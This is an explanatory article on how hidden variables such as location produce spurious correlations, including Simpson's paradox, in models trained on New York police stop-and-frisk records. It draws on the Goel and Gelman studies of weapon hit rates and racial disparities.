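# Hidden variables and spurious correlations in models trained on police stop records

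## What do police stop records contain, and what are models trained to predict from them?

A predictive model is a rule, fitted to past cases, that uses the known facts of a new case to estimate something not yet known about it. A hidden variable is anything that affects the outcome but is not among the model's inputs, either because nobody recorded it or because it was withheld from the model. A model fitted to administrative files can pick up a spurious correlation, which is an association between an input and the outcome that holds in those files because of a hidden variable, and that weakens, vanishes or reverses when that variable's distribution changes. New York City's records of pedestrian stops are useful for studying this problem because they are public, contain millions of rows and include the place of each stop, so a researcher can withhold the place from a model and see what errors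 result.

### Stop-and-frisk in New York

Stop-and-frisk is the police practice of briefly detaining a pedestrian, asking questions and sometimes patting down the person's clothing. Since the Supreme Court's 1968 decision in *Terry v. Ohio*, US police have needed "reasonable suspicion" to make a stop. *Precinct or Prejudice?* (Goel, Rao and Shroff, 2016) describes this as facts an officer can put into words that would lead a reasonable person to suspect a crime. Reasonable suspicion is more than a hunch but less than probable cause, which is the standard for an arrest or a full search. A frisk requires a reasonable suspicion that the person is armed and dangerous.

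The Thurgood Marshall Institute's *Analyzing the first year of NYC police encounter data* describes the three levels into which the New York City Police Department (NYPD) sorts its encounters. At Level 1, an officer may request information without suspecting anything. At Level 2, the officer may ask accusatory questions, but the person can still walk away. The officer may hold someone only at Level 3, the "Terry stop", which is also the only level that requires a stop report. The boundary between Levels 2 and 3 depends on whether a reasonable person would have felt free to leave, which is often unclear on the street.

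Officers recorded about 4.8 million stops between 2003 and 2012, according to the yearly counts in *Stop-and-Frisk Data*, which the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) compiles from police figures. More than 80% of the people stopped in the later part of that period were Black or Hispanic, though those groups made up about half the city's population. The table gives the NYCLU's figures for selected years.

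| Year | Recorded stops | Share ending without arrest or summons |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 160,851 | 87% |
| 2011 | 685,724 | 88% |
| 2013 | 191,851 | 88% |
| 2014 | 45,787 | 82% |
| 2021 | 8,947 | 61% |
| 2024 | 25,386 | 69% |

On August 12, 2013, a federal court ruled in the class action *Floyd v. City of New York* that the NYPD's stop practices were unconstitutional. The stops violated the Fourth Amendment because they lacked the required justification, and the Fourteenth because they were racially discriminatory. The court ordered reforms and appointed an independent monitor. Recorded stops had begun to fall the year before, so the ruling cannot explain the whole decline. They kept falling for most of the following decade, then rose again from 2022. A police spokesperson said there were under 30,000 in 2025 (Chaffers (2026), in *NYPD specialized units keep making unconstitutional stops*).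 The current monitor, Mylan Denerstein, told the court in February 2026 that after twelve years of oversight the department had still not reached substantial compliance (Denerstein (2026), in *2025 End of Year Monitor Update*).

### What the form records

Most research on these stops uses data from the UF-250 form, which officers filled in by hand until the department moved to electronic forms in 2017. Goel and colleagues used all 2.9 million stops recorded from 2008 to 2012, and their paper lists the form's main fields.

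Several fields record the date and time of the stop, its GPS coordinates and precinct, whether it took place in public housing, on public transit or in neither, and whether it was indoors or outdoors. Others record the person's sex, race, build, age, height and weight. In a few more, the officer notes how many minutes he or she watched the person before the stop, whether he or she was in uniform, and whether the stop followed a "radio run", meaning a call from the dispatcher.

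That last field separates two different kinds of police work. *Compliance Snapshot of NYPD’s Stop, Frisk, and Search Practices* (Denerstein, 2026) reports that, in the monitor's audit for the last quarter of 2025, half of the 206 lawful radio-run stops ended in an arrest, compared with 18% of the lawful stops that officers began on their own initiative. A model without this field would lack important information about how likely a stop is to end in an arrest.

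The officer also records the reasons for the stop, naming a suspected crime from 113 categories and ticking one or more boxes for the circumstances. Some boxes refer to something another person could in principle check, such as "fits description" or "witness report". Others rest on the officer's reading of behaviour or clothing, such as "furtive movements", "suspicious bulge" or "evasive response". "High crime area" describes the place more than the person, so a model that receives this box has crude information about location even if the coordinates and precinct are removed.

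The remaining fields record what happened next. In the 2008–2012 records, officers frisked the person in 56% of stops, searched them in 9%, made an arrest in 6% and issued a summons (a ticket) in another 6%. The form also has boxes for whether the officer found a weapon or drugs.

Officers fill in the whole form after the stop, when they already know how it turned out, even though they must have a suspected crime in mind before they act. The form also serves as their legal justification for the stop. Goel and colleagues cite evidence that officers follow "scripts of suspicion" when they fill it in, and *Thirty-First Report of the Independent Monitor* (Denerstein, 2026) reports that they still do. Officers who stop people on suspicion of carrying a weapon often report "a rectangular bulge" or an "L-shaped object", using the same wording for stops that look quite different on video. A ticked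 box is therefore evidence about the officer's writing habits as well as about what the officer saw. The data that Goel and colleagues used don't identify the officer, so those habits are a hidden variable for any model built on the data.

### Stops that never reach the file

NYPD officers must file a report for every Level 3 stop, but they often do not. The NYPD Monitor's team reviews body-camera video and checks whether each stop it finds has a report. In the raw sample for 2025, 26% of stops had no report. But the team had drawn a fixed number of videos from each category of encounter, so the sample did not match the citywide mix. After reweighting the sample to match that mix, the monitor estimated in a corrected report published on October 6, 2026 that 18% of stops in 2025, more than 5,500, went unreported. The equivalent figure for 2022 was 40%.

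Quarterly figures are much less reliable. The unreported share fell from 29% in the third quarter of 2025 (NYPD Monitor, 2026) to 18% in the fourth, but the fourth-quarter figure is based on only 38 stops, 7 of them unreported. If those stops were a simple random sample, the result would be compatible with a true rate of about 9% to 33%. These audits also exclude every stop for which the officer never switched the camera on.

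Some unreported stops are in the department's records under another label. For CUNY ISLG's *An Examination of NYPD Stop and Frisk Practices* (2025), a court-approved study by an institute at the City University of New York, retired judges reviewed footage and paperwork from the spring of 2022. Officers had filed no stop report for 23% of the people in encounters that the officers themselves had labelled stops. The study also found undocumented stops in 3% of low-level encounters, which can be a lot of people because officers classify 98% of all their encounters as Level 1. In Chicago, too, *Chicago Police Promised to ‘Fix’ Secret Traffic Stops* (Sabino, 2026) found that half of traffic stops went unreported to the agencies that oversee them.

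There is reason to doubt that officers skip stop reports at random, so the records may be biased as well as incomplete. Denerstein told the court that when the department reviewed video from southern Brooklyn in late 2024, all but one of the officers involved in undocumented stops belonged to specialized units that look for guns and violent crime. Those units also make unlawful stops more often than other officers do, and unlawful stops lead to fewer arrests. In the last quarter of 2025, 5% of unlawful stops ended in an arrest, compared with 38% of lawful stops. If officers are also less likely to report unlawful stops, the records overstate how often stops lead to arrest. It is plausible that they are less likely to report them, but the audits do not establish it.

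### Three outcomes a model can predict

A model needs an outcome to learn, and researchers have mostly chosen among three. They differ in how much depends on the officer.

Of the outcomes that models are trained to predict, finding a weapon depends least on the officer's discretion. Goel and colleagues chose it for that reason, and restricted their analysis to the 760,502 stops in which the suspected crime was criminal possession of a weapon, so that the outcome would match the stated suspicion. The weapons found were typically knives, and about one in ten was a gun. The outcome still depends partly on the officer, because one who does not frisk will usually not find a concealed weapon. "No weapon found" therefore covers both people who had none and people whom nobody checked.

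After stopping someone, an officer decides separately whether to arrest them. Officers do not arrest everyone found with a weapon, and they may arrest a person stopped over a suspected weapon for something unrelated, such as drugs. Arrest rates are therefore hard to interpret. If stopped white people are arrested more often than stopped Black people, officers may be demanding stronger evidence before they stop a white person, or they may be too ready to arrest white people once stopped. Goel and colleagues take this point from an earlier study of New York's stops by Andrew Gelman, Jeffrey Fagan and Alex Kiss.

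Stop forms have no field for later offending, the outcome courts care about when they decide whether to release someone. Researchers have to link a person to later records, usually of arrests, so the label depends partly on where the department sends its officers and on the discretion of those the person meets next. The best-known data of this kind concern COMPAS, a commercial risk score that US courts have used. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) counts 81 uses of the COMPAS data in the fairness research it surveys, second only to a census extract, and questions whether the data are suitable as a general benchmark.

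### How a model learns from the form, and how to score it

The model that Goel and colleagues built shows the procedure. Its inputs are fields that an officer could have known just before the stop: the person's description, the time, the setting, the ticked reasons, the precinct, and how often nearby stops had turned up weapons the year before. It excludes frisks and searches, since those come after the decision that the model is meant to inform. The method is logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and squeezes the total into a probability:

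P(weapon) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = Σ αₖxₖ + Σ βₖₗxₖxₗ

Each x is an input, such as whether the officer ticked "suspicious bulge", coded 1 for yes and 0 for no. The α weights apply to single inputs and the β weights to pairs, so a bulge can count for more on a radio run than on other stops. With all the pairs included, the model has 7,705 variables. Fitting it means choosing the weights that make its predictions best match known outcomes.

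The training data, which are the cases used to fit the model, are 301,513 weapon stops from 2009 and 2010. The test data, which are held back to check the result, are 288,158 weapon stops from 2011 and 2012. Testing on later years is a more demanding test than using a random sample of the same years, because conditions may have changed in between. The test data still come from the same city and police force, and include only recorded stops.

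The hit rate is the share of stops that find what the officer was looking for. If 1,000 weapon stops produce 30 weapons, the hit rate is 3%. Suppose a model selects the 60 stops it ranks as most likely to produce a weapon, and 15 of them do. Its precision, the share of selected stops that produce a weapon, is 15 out of 60, or 25%. Its recall, the share of all the weapons that were found in those stops, is 15 out of 30, or 50%. The counts are invented, but the proportions come from Goel and colleagues, who found that the highest-ranked 6% of stops yielded half the weapons. Reaching 90% recall required 58% of stops, and at that point precision is only about one and a half times the hit rate. Recall here covers only weapons found in recorded stops, and nobody knows how many others the police missed.

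A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often the outcome occurs. If a calibrated model gives each of 500 stops a 10% chance of producing a weapon, about 50 of them should produce one. Goel and colleagues estimated that in 43% of the weapon stops in 2011 and 2012 the chance of finding a weapon was at most 1%, and they argued that such a low chance casts doubt on whether officers had reasonable suspicion. That argument would be considerably weaker if stops with a predicted chance of 1% actually produced weapons 5% of the time.

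A model can also be well calibrated in one period and poorly calibrated in another. About 12% of stops ended in an arrest or summons in 2011, and about 31% did in 2024. A model fitted to the 2011 stops would give estimates far too low for 2024, unless its inputs explained the change. Such a difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is used on is called distribution shift.

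### Where such models are in use

Goel and colleagues intended police to use their work, so they simplified the model to a scoring rule with three weighted criteria, which recovers most of the weapons with 8% of the stops. It is much less clear whether the NYPD uses anything similar today. In October 2026 its commissioner, Jessica Tisch, credited record-low shooting numbers to putting officers "exactly where and when the data tells us they are needed most", according to Police1's *NYPD data shows record-low numbers of shooting victims in first 9 months* (2026). She did not name a predictive model, and a department can send officers to the locations of last month's shootings without one.

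AI has also been used to oversee the stops. With the court's approval, researchers affiliated with Stanford University applied AI tools to body-camera recordings from 2022 to 2024, looking for signs of constitutional compliance in what officers say and how they say it (NYPD Monitor's *Resource Hub*). Those tools analyze speech, so they don't rely on the tick-boxes on the stop form.

### Three ways the records mislead

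A hidden variable can make an input look informative when it only tracks something else. For example, a person's description may track where the stop took place if the model isn't given the location. Missing people cause a different error, because the model learns only from those whom officers chose to stop and report, while its users may apply it to everyone on the street. A proxy label is a recorded outcome that stands in for the one of interest, as arrest does for offending, so a model trained on it learns about police activity as well as behaviour. For example, Vital City's *The State of Crime in New York City, Midyear 2026* (2026) points out that a rise in fare-evasion complaints may reflect closer police attention without any increase in fare evasion.

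## How does a hidden variable produce a correlation that fails elsewhere?

Suppose a model learns from stop records how often officers find a weapon in stops where they tick "furtive movements". Its estimate is an average over all the training stops with that tick, which may come from neighbourhoods with very different hit rates. If more of the ticked stops later come from a neighbourhood where few people carry weapons, the average falls, even though nothing has changed within any neighbourhood.

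### An average whose weights can move

Let y be the outcome, x the inputs that the model receives, and c a hidden variable, in this case the area. The expression p(y|x) means the probability of y among cases with inputs x. It follows from the rules of probability that

p(y|x) = Σ p(y|x,c) · p(c|x), summing over every value of c

The hit rate among ticked stops is the average of each area's hit rate for ticked stops, weighted by that area's share of all ticked stops. The weights, p(c|x), depend on how many stops police make in each area and how often officers there tick the box.

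Ordinary training chooses the model with the smallest average error on the training data, which pushes the model's estimate towards p(y|x) in those data. The estimate therefore depends on the mix of areas in the training data. If that mix later changes, p(y|x) changes with it, even when p(y|x,c) stays the same.

Storkey (2009), in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, calls this "source component shift" and thinks it may be the most common kind of distribution shift. One of his examples is a product made in several factories, where each factory's share depends on the retailer's supply chain. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, describe a medical case that is closer to the stop records. A model trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from three American hospitals used the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image.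 Technicians at different hospitals put the token in slightly different positions, which helped the model predict how common the disease was among the patients.

Many methods for handling distribution shift assume covariate shift, in which some inputs become more or less common but the probability of each outcome given the inputs, p(y|x), stays the same. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) points out that p(y|x) stays the same if the hidden variable affects the outcome only through the observed inputs. If it also affects the outcome in another way, the inputs, the outcome and the relation between them can all change at once.

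### Two areas and one tick-box

In an invented example, police make 1,000 stops in each of two areas, A and B. The hit rate is 10% in A and 2% in B, whether or not the officer ticks "furtive movements", so the tick doesn't help predict a hit within either area. But officers tick the box in 20% of A's stops and 80% of B's.

| | Unticked stops | Weapons found | Ticked stops | Weapons found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
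| Area A | 800 | 80 | 200 | 20 |
| Area B | 200 | 4 | 800 | 16 |
| Both | 1,000 | 84 (8.4%) | 1,000 | 36 (3.6%) |

For ticked stops, the formula gives 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%. For unticked stops, it gives 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 2% = 8.4%. A model without area as an input learns to predict less than half the chance of a weapon when the box is ticked, even though the tick makes no difference within either area.

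The usual test on held-out data would not reveal the problem. If a researcher held back a random tenth of the 2,000 stops, the model would be well calibrated on them, apart from chance variation, because they come from the same mix. More data from that mix would not help either, since 3.6% and 8.4% are the correct pooled rates. Storkey points out more generally that a model's good performance without a shift is not evidence that it will perform well under one.

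Suppose the police use the model to discourage stops with a predicted hit rate below 5%. In A, the model drops the 200 ticked stops, which found weapons as often as the rest, and so misses 20 of the area's 100 weapons. In B, it keeps the 200 unticked stops, which yield only 4 weapons. The model predicts an 8.4% chance of finding a weapon in each of those 200 stops, but the actual chance is 2%. Over both areas, the model selects 1,000 stops and finds 84 weapons. A rule that used the area would select all 1,000 of A's stops and find 100.

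The correlation can also change sign. Suppose officers in A start ticking the box in 80% of stops and officers in B in only 20%, while each area's number of stops and hit rate stay the same. The pooled hit rate is then 8.4% for ticked stops and 3.6% for unticked ones. A model trained before the change would wrongly rank unticked stops above ticked ones.

### When the tick does mean something

In a second version of the example, the tick is useful evidence in both areas. The hit rate in A is 9% for unticked stops and 14% for ticked ones, and in B it is 1% and 2.25%. Officers tick the box as often as in the first version, so A's weapons come from 72 unticked and 28 ticked stops, and B's from 2 unticked and 18 ticked stops. Pooled, the hit rate is 7.4% for unticked stops and 4.6% for ticked ones. The model therefore learns that a tick lowers the hit rate, although it raises the rate in each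 area.

Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, after a 1951 paper by Edward Simpson, though others had described it around 1900. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) distinguishes several varieties. The original version of the two-area example is "Yule's association paradox", in which an association appears in the pooled data but in none of the groups. The second version is an "association reversal".

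A reversal needs two conditions. First, the input has to be related to the hidden variable. If officers in both areas ticked the box in half of all stops, the pooled rates would be 8.1% for ticked stops and 5% for unticked ones, the same direction as within each area. Second, the difference between the groups has to be larger than the difference between ticked and unticked stops within them. In the example, an unticked stop in A is much more likely to produce a weapon than a ticked stop in B. Simulations cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggest that at most about 3% of randomly generated tables of counts show a reversal. It is unclear whether reversals are as rare in real data, where officers in one area may fill in forms in the same way. Milder distortions, in which the pooled association is stronger or weaker than the one in every group, are more common than full reversals.

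In an experiment by Reddy and colleagues, the outcome depends on an observed input and a hidden confounder whose average level differs between environments. The outcome rises with the input within every environment, but a linear regression fitted to the pooled data slopes downwards. Three methods designed to handle distribution shift behaved similarly.

If the hidden variable was recorded, the standard correction uses the same weights for ticked and unticked stops, replacing p(c|x) with p(c), each area's share of all stops. In the original example, this gives 6% for both kinds of stop, so the false effect disappears. In the second version, it gives 8.1% with the tick and 5% without it. The correction is harder if nobody recorded the area. *Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding* (2026) treats the hidden groups as components of a mixture that a statistical method might recover from the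 data, but recovering them does not by itself identify a causal effect.

Sometimes the other inputs partly stand in for the hidden variable. If they nearly identify the area, as a precinct number would, then p(c|x) is close to 0 or 1 for every stop, and the prediction mixes little information from different areas. Storkey makes the general point that the more easily the inputs distinguish data sources, the less a change in the sources' proportions matters.

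### When the hidden variable accounts for the whole shift

The examples assumed that hit rates within each area stay fixed. Srivastava, Hashimoto and Liang (2020), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations via Human Annotations*, state the assumption as an equation:

p(y|x,c) in training = p(y|x,c) in use

For the stop records, the assumption is that a stop with the same ticks (x) in the same area (c) has the same chance of producing a weapon in both data sets. If this assumption holds, c accounts for the whole change in the relation between inputs and outcome, and the problem becomes a covariate shift in x and c together. Srivastava and colleagues base a robust training method on it, with c hidden when the model is in use.

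They also say when the equation holds. Draw a graph in which arrows run from causes to effects, and add a variable z that records whether a case belongs to the training data or to the data on which the model is used. The equation holds whenever x and c together "d-separate" y from z, which means that they block every path between y and z. A path is any chain of arrows that connects two variables, whichever way the arrows point. Reddy and colleagues set out the rules for blocking one:

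- In a chain (P → Q → R), or a fork, where Q causes both of the others (P ← Q → R), information passes between P and R until someone fixes the value of Q. Fixing Q blocks the path.
- In a collider (P → Q ← R), the path is already blocked. Fixing Q, or anything that Q causes, opens it.

Srivastava and colleagues illustrate the condition with heart disease. In the general population, obesity predicts heart disease, so a model trained there learns to rely on it. Hospital staff then use the model in a rehabilitation centre full of recent smokers, who are often underweight and have a high risk of heart disease. The model will tend to underestimate their risk. Smoking affects both heart disease and who ends up in the centre, which creates a fork (data set ← smoking → heart disease). Knowing a patient's weight doesn't block the fork, since a patient at the centre is still more likely to be a smoker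 than someone of the same weight elsewhere. Knowing whether the patient smokes blocks the fork, so the data set the patient came from then provides no further information about heart disease.

That conclusion depends on smoking being the only relevant difference. If the centre's patients are also older, and age affects heart disease, there is a second fork through age, and c has to include age. D-separation is sufficient for the equation. Srivastava and colleagues also describe it as necessary, which is true only if we rule out coincidences in which the influences along two open paths cancel exactly.

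Location may explain one shift but not another. If a department changes only the number of stops it makes in each place, and not the kinds of stops, location could account for the whole shift. Location is a much less plausible explanation for the rise in New York's arrest and summons rate between 2011 and 2024. After a court ruling between those years, officers may well have begun to demand stronger evidence before stopping someone on the same street for the same stated reason.

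If the outcome determines which stops enter the training data, no hidden variable can fully account for the difference between those data and other stops. Suppose officers skip the paperwork when a stop turns up nothing. In the causal graph, an arrow then runs directly from the outcome, y, to whether the stop enters the training data, z, and holding other variables fixed cannot block it. Storkey calls this sample selection bias.

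Even when the condition holds, a model trained only in area A has no stops from which to learn area B's hit rates. The training data must include some cases from every group on which people will use the model, or the developer must have a good reason to think that the groups are alike.

Reddy and colleagues describe a stricter form of stability, in which the hidden variable fixes the joint distribution of inputs and outcome, p(x,y|c). The swap in ticking habits would violate it, because the box would become more common in A and rarer in B, but it would satisfy the equation that Srivastava and colleagues use. In practice, even that weaker equation might fail after such a swap. Officers who begin ticking a box more freely probably do so on weaker evidence, so a tick in the same area would mean less than it did before.

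### Confounders, effect modifiers, mediators and colliders

Area is a confounder in the original two-area example because it influences both how often officers tick the box and how often they find a weapon. Leaving area out creates an association between a ticked box and finding a weapon.

An effect modifier changes how strongly an input is related to the outcome. For example, when an officer ticks the box "fits description" on a radio run, the description may come from a caller who saw someone with a gun an hour ago, but when the officer initiates the stop, it may come from a vague bulletin. A model without the radio-run field gives the box a single, average weight. That weight becomes wrong if radio runs become more or less common, even if officers tick the box equally often on both kinds of stop.

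Srivastava and colleagues simulated an extreme case, using patients' own reports of symptoms and a noisy clinical measurement to predict pregnancy. Age is the effect modifier, because adolescents are more likely to lie about their symptoms. The reports are an excellent guide if 5% of patients lie, but their correlation with pregnancy reverses if 80% do. Models trained in the ordinary way on mostly truthful patients relied on the reports and did badly on adolescents, although the clinical measurement was equally reliable for everyone.

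One variable can be both a confounder and an effect modifier. In the second version of the two-area example, area affects both how often officers tick the box and how much difference a tick makes (5 percentage points in A and 1.25 in B). *De-paradox Tree* (2026) treats an imbalance in a confounder and a difference in effects as separate sources of Simpson's paradox that often occur together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reserves the term for cases in which the association changes in the same way in every group. Under that definition, a difference in effects produces the paradox only if the groups also differ in how common the input is.

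A mediator lies on the causal path from the input to the outcome. When an officer sees a bulge, frisks the person because of it and finds a knife, the frisk is the mediator. If the department tells its officers to frisk less often, a bulge will lead to fewer finds even though as many people are carrying knives as before. A model trained under the old policy will then overestimate the hit rate.

Data alone cannot distinguish a mediator from a confounder, because both structures can produce identical statistics. The difference matters when estimating an input's effect. Comparing people within the same area removes distortion from a confounder, but comparing only people whom officers frisked holds a mediator fixed and so removes part of the effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the medical example of birth control pills, which can cause blood clots directly but also prevent pregnancy,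 another cause of clots. A researcher who wants the pill's total effect should therefore not hold pregnancy fixed.

A collider is a common effect of two other variables, and holding it fixed in an analysis can create a correlation between them. Being stopped is a collider that police stop records hold fixed, because they include only people who were stopped. Imagine 1,000 pedestrians, half of them on a heavily patrolled street, and suppose 10% of the people both on and off that street have a visible bulge in their clothing. Officers stop everyone with a bulge, and on the patrolled street they also stop a fifth of the others. In the resulting records, 36% of the people stopped on the patrolled street have a bulge, compared with 100% of those stopped elsewhere. Bulge and street are unrelated among all pedestrians but strongly related among those stopped. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious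 Correlations* (2021) lists selection alongside confounding as a source of non-causal associations, and gives the example of training data that include only films with at least 100 reviews.

### Withheld from the model or missing from the form

New York's records include the location of each stop, so location is hidden only if a researcher withholds it. Srivastava and colleagues withheld it to serve as the unmeasured variable, and gave their models 27 of the reasons that officers report for stops. Using the recorded locations, anyone can compute the hit rate for a given reason in each area and check whether it stays the same from one year to the next.

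However, "location" could mean the borough, the precinct or the block. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions geographical cases in which an association reverses when the spatial scale changes. Scale may stand in for causal variables, though it isn't a cause itself. Dividing the stops by borough could therefore leave a good deal of confounding between the precincts within each borough.

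Each form documents one stop and does not record patrol intensity, meaning how many officers were on the street and how long they had been there. Two precincts with the same number of stops may have had very different numbers of police. The precinct can serve as a rough substitute for patrol intensity while deployment stays the same, but if commanders move officers, the hit rate for a given ticked box in a given precinct may change.

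The form also leaves out most of what the officer saw, since officers can tick the same box for very different sights. Body-camera footage might recover some of the difference, but most of the research covers years for which only the ticked boxes are available. Nobody can calculate p(y|x,c) for variables like this or check that it is stable, so any claim that it is stable has to rest on knowledge of how police work.

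### Should "spurious" mean non-causal or unstable?

In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that does not reflect a causal relation between the two variables and usually arises from coincidence or a common cause. Some machine-learning papers keep that meaning, including the survey *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) and *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026), which studies the memory of AI agents, but most do not. Bell and Wang coded 287 machine-learning papers on spurious correlations and shortcuts, allowing more than one category per paper. Only 12 (4%) relied on a causal definition, while 126 (44%) objected to a correlation because it fails to generalize to new data. Papers also objected that a correlation was irrelevant to the task (36%), harmful (28%) or not one a human would use (18%).

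The best argument for the causal definition is that causal relations tend to hold when the setting changes. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) gives the example of reviews that tend to praise pizza and complain about sushi. Changing the dish named in a review wouldn't change the reviewer's opinion, and the pattern could reverse in another set of reviews. An association that comes directly from the causal process would fail only if the words changed their meaning.

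But non-causal correlations can be very stable. Bell and Wang point out that the tides and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon. A model could therefore predict tides reasonably well from night-time brightness, even though altering the tide would not change the light. Reddy and colleagues cite a 2024 benchmark study of 16 prediction tasks by Nastl and Hardt, in which models that used every available input did better than models restricted to causal ones, both on familiar data and in new settings. Reddy and colleagues explain this by hidden confounding, in which a non-causal input can carry information about the hidden variable. The "high crime area" box on the stop form might carry such information.

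Calling an input spurious also doesn't settle whether a model should ignore it. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) separates features that are irrelevant to the label from features the label depends on, and argues that the second kind is more common in language tasks. *Spawrious* (2023), a benchmark for image classifiers, also accepts that spurious features are not always harmful, since people use context too. It counts a feature as harmful when that feature is enough to trigger a prediction even though the object is not in the image.

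The causal definition of "spurious" is close to useless for stop records. Ticking a box after a stop cannot cause the person stopped to have been carrying a weapon, so every correlation between a tick and a weapon would count as spurious, even one that held in every precinct and every year. It makes more sense to call a correlation spurious when it changes from one precinct or year to another.

The drawback of this definition is that someone must say which changes matter, since no correlation survives every conceivable change. Bell and Wang complain that researchers rarely specify the settings to which a model should generalize. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* leaves the analyst to judge which changes matter for each use. In the two-area example, the tick is a good guide to next year's stops if the model covers both areas and officers keep their habits, but it is spurious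 for a commander who applies the model in area B alone.

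## How much of the pattern in New York's stops does location explain?

In New York's records, comparing people within the same place removes more than half of the racial gap in how often stops turn up a weapon, but it widens the gap in how often police stop people. Location therefore does not fully explain either gap, although police have defended the large number of stops of Black and Hispanic people by pointing to the neighbourhoods where crime is highest.

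### Stops compared with earlier arrests

In *An Analysis of the New York City Police Department's “Stop-and-Frisk” Policy*, Gelman, Fagan and Kiss (2007) studied 125,000 stops from January 1998 to March 1999. To estimate how many stops to expect of each group, they used the group's arrests in 1997 as a stand-in for its offending. Across the city, there were 1.24 stops per 1997 arrest for white people, 1.54 for Black people and 1.72 for Hispanic people. On that measure, police stopped Black people 23% more often than white people, and Hispanic people 39% more often.

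To separate the effect of place, they modelled the number of stops of each group in each of 75 precincts:

expected stops = (15/12) · n · e^(μ + α + β + ε)

Here n is the number of arrests of that group in that precinct in 1997, and 15/12 scales a year of arrests to fifteen months of stops. μ sets the overall level, α varies by ethnic group, β varies by precinct, and ε accounts for the remaining variation. The model is multilevel, meaning it treats the precinct terms as draws from a common distribution. This makes the estimates for precincts with few stops more stable. Gelman and colleagues fitted the model separately for four types of suspected crime and for three bands of precinct, sorted by the Black share of the population.

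In precincts where fewer than 10% of residents were Black, the α for violent-crime stops was 0.40 for Black people and −0.53 for white people, so the stop rate for Black people was e^0.93, or about 2.5, times the rate for white people. Across all precincts, relative to earlier arrests in the same precinct, officers stopped Black people about 2.5 times as often as white people for violent crimes and 1.8 times as often for weapons offences. They stopped Hispanic people 1.9 and 1.6 times as often as white people for the same offences. The gaps were smaller for property and drug crimes, and in some precincts officers stopped Black people less often than white people for those crimes.

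Adjusting for precinct made the main gaps larger, partly because the citywide figures pool all types of crime, including those with small or reversed gaps. Another possible reason is that, based on the fitted values of μ, police made only about half as many violent-crime stops per earlier arrest in the precincts with the largest Black populations as in those with the smallest. Arrests of Black people presumably came largely from the precincts with large Black populations, so the citywide average understated the gap within each precinct.

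The baseline is the model's weak point because police make the arrests as well as the stops. If they arrested Black people too readily in 1997, the baseline n is too high and the model understates the gap. Gelman and colleagues did not conclude that the department had discriminated, since good police work may require questioning many people about a single crime.

### Hit rates across the city and within areas

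Goel and colleagues measured the hit rate, the share of stops that found a weapon, for weapon stops in 2011 and 2012. It was 11% for white people, 3.6% for Hispanic people and 2.5% for Black people. A low hit rate suggests that officers acted on weak evidence, but in certain places they may have stopped people of every race on weak evidence.

One of the location inputs to their logistic regression is the "local hit rate". For a stop at location s, this is a weighted average over all the weapon stops of the previous year:

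h(s) = Σ yᵢ · exp(−dᵢ²/2) / Σ exp(−dᵢ²/2)

Here yᵢ is 1 if police found a weapon in stop i and 0 if they did not, and dᵢ is the distance in kilometres from s to that stop. A stop at the same spot has a weight of 1, a stop one kilometre away 0.61, and a stop three kilometres away 0.01. Because these stops come from the previous year, the model never uses results from after the stop it is predicting.

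On the 2011–2012 test data, the model had an AUC of 83%. This means the model gives a randomly chosen stop that produced a weapon a higher probability of producing one than a randomly chosen stop that did not 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its predictions were also well calibrated within precincts and racial groups, which matters more for the comparisons that follow.

Goel and colleagues then divided each of the city's 77 precincts by type of location (public housing, public transit or neither) and averaged the model's predictions for each area. Hit rates ranged from below 1% in some public housing to above 30% for transit stops in certain precincts. Within areas, the hit rate for white people was on average 2.0 times the rate for Black people, weighting each area by its number of stops. Police stopped few white people in most of the areas with low hit rates.

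The share of the gap that location explains depends on the scale used to measure it. The excess over equal rates falls by 71%, from 3.5 down to 1. On a logarithmic scale, which treats every doubling alike, the gap falls by 54%. Neither figure is very precise. White people made up only 4% of those stopped, or about 11,500 people spread over as many as 231 areas, so the estimates for many areas depend heavily on the model.

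Besides location, stops of white and Black people may differ in the time of day, the person's age or the stated reason. Goel and colleagues therefore took 178,742 stops of Black people, changed the recorded race to white, left every other input alone and ran the model again. The average predicted chance of finding a weapon rose from 2.5% to 3.8%. The rate for white people was higher in nearly every area, so a few unusual precincts cannot explain the difference. The researchers took this as a sign that officers stopped Black people on less evidence than "similarly situated" white people. They could not tell whether officers knowingly applied a lower standard or overestimated how many Black people carry weapons.

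### Public housing and the street

The same technique can change the location instead of the race. In 2011 and 2012, police stopped 42,941 Black people in public housing on suspicion of carrying a weapon, and found weapons on 1% of them. The model estimates that this rate would have been 1.3% if those people had been white and otherwise identical, and 2% if they had still been Black but on the street in the same precinct.

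The setting therefore made more difference than race in this group. The 2% figure means that street stops produced weapons about twice as often as public housing stops with the same recorded features, not that walking out of a building makes someone more likely to carry a knife. The most natural explanation is that officers needed less reason to stop someone in public housing. Lawsuits over these stops support this explanation because they revealed training materials that told officers to question people in the buildings without reasonable suspicion of trespass.

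This is the same confounding as in the earlier two-area example, but in real data. A model given a person's race but no information about location would use race partly as a proxy for public housing and other places with low hit rates. Its predictions for white people would be too high in public housing and too low on transit in precincts where most stops succeed.

### The same tick in different precincts

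Location also changed how much the other inputs mattered. Goel and colleagues list the ten most positive and the ten most negative weights in their model, and 15 of these 20 involve a particular precinct, including all ten of the most negative.

The largest extra weight, −1.30, applies when an officer in precinct 69 ticks "suspicious clothing". In a logistic regression, a weight of −1.30 multiplies the odds of finding a weapon by e^−1.30, or about 0.27. The same tick has an extra weight of −1.03 in precinct 71, and "drug transaction" has large negative weights in precincts 70, 109 and 114. A model that gave each tick one weight for the whole city would miss these differences. In the previous section's terms, the precinct is an effect modifier.

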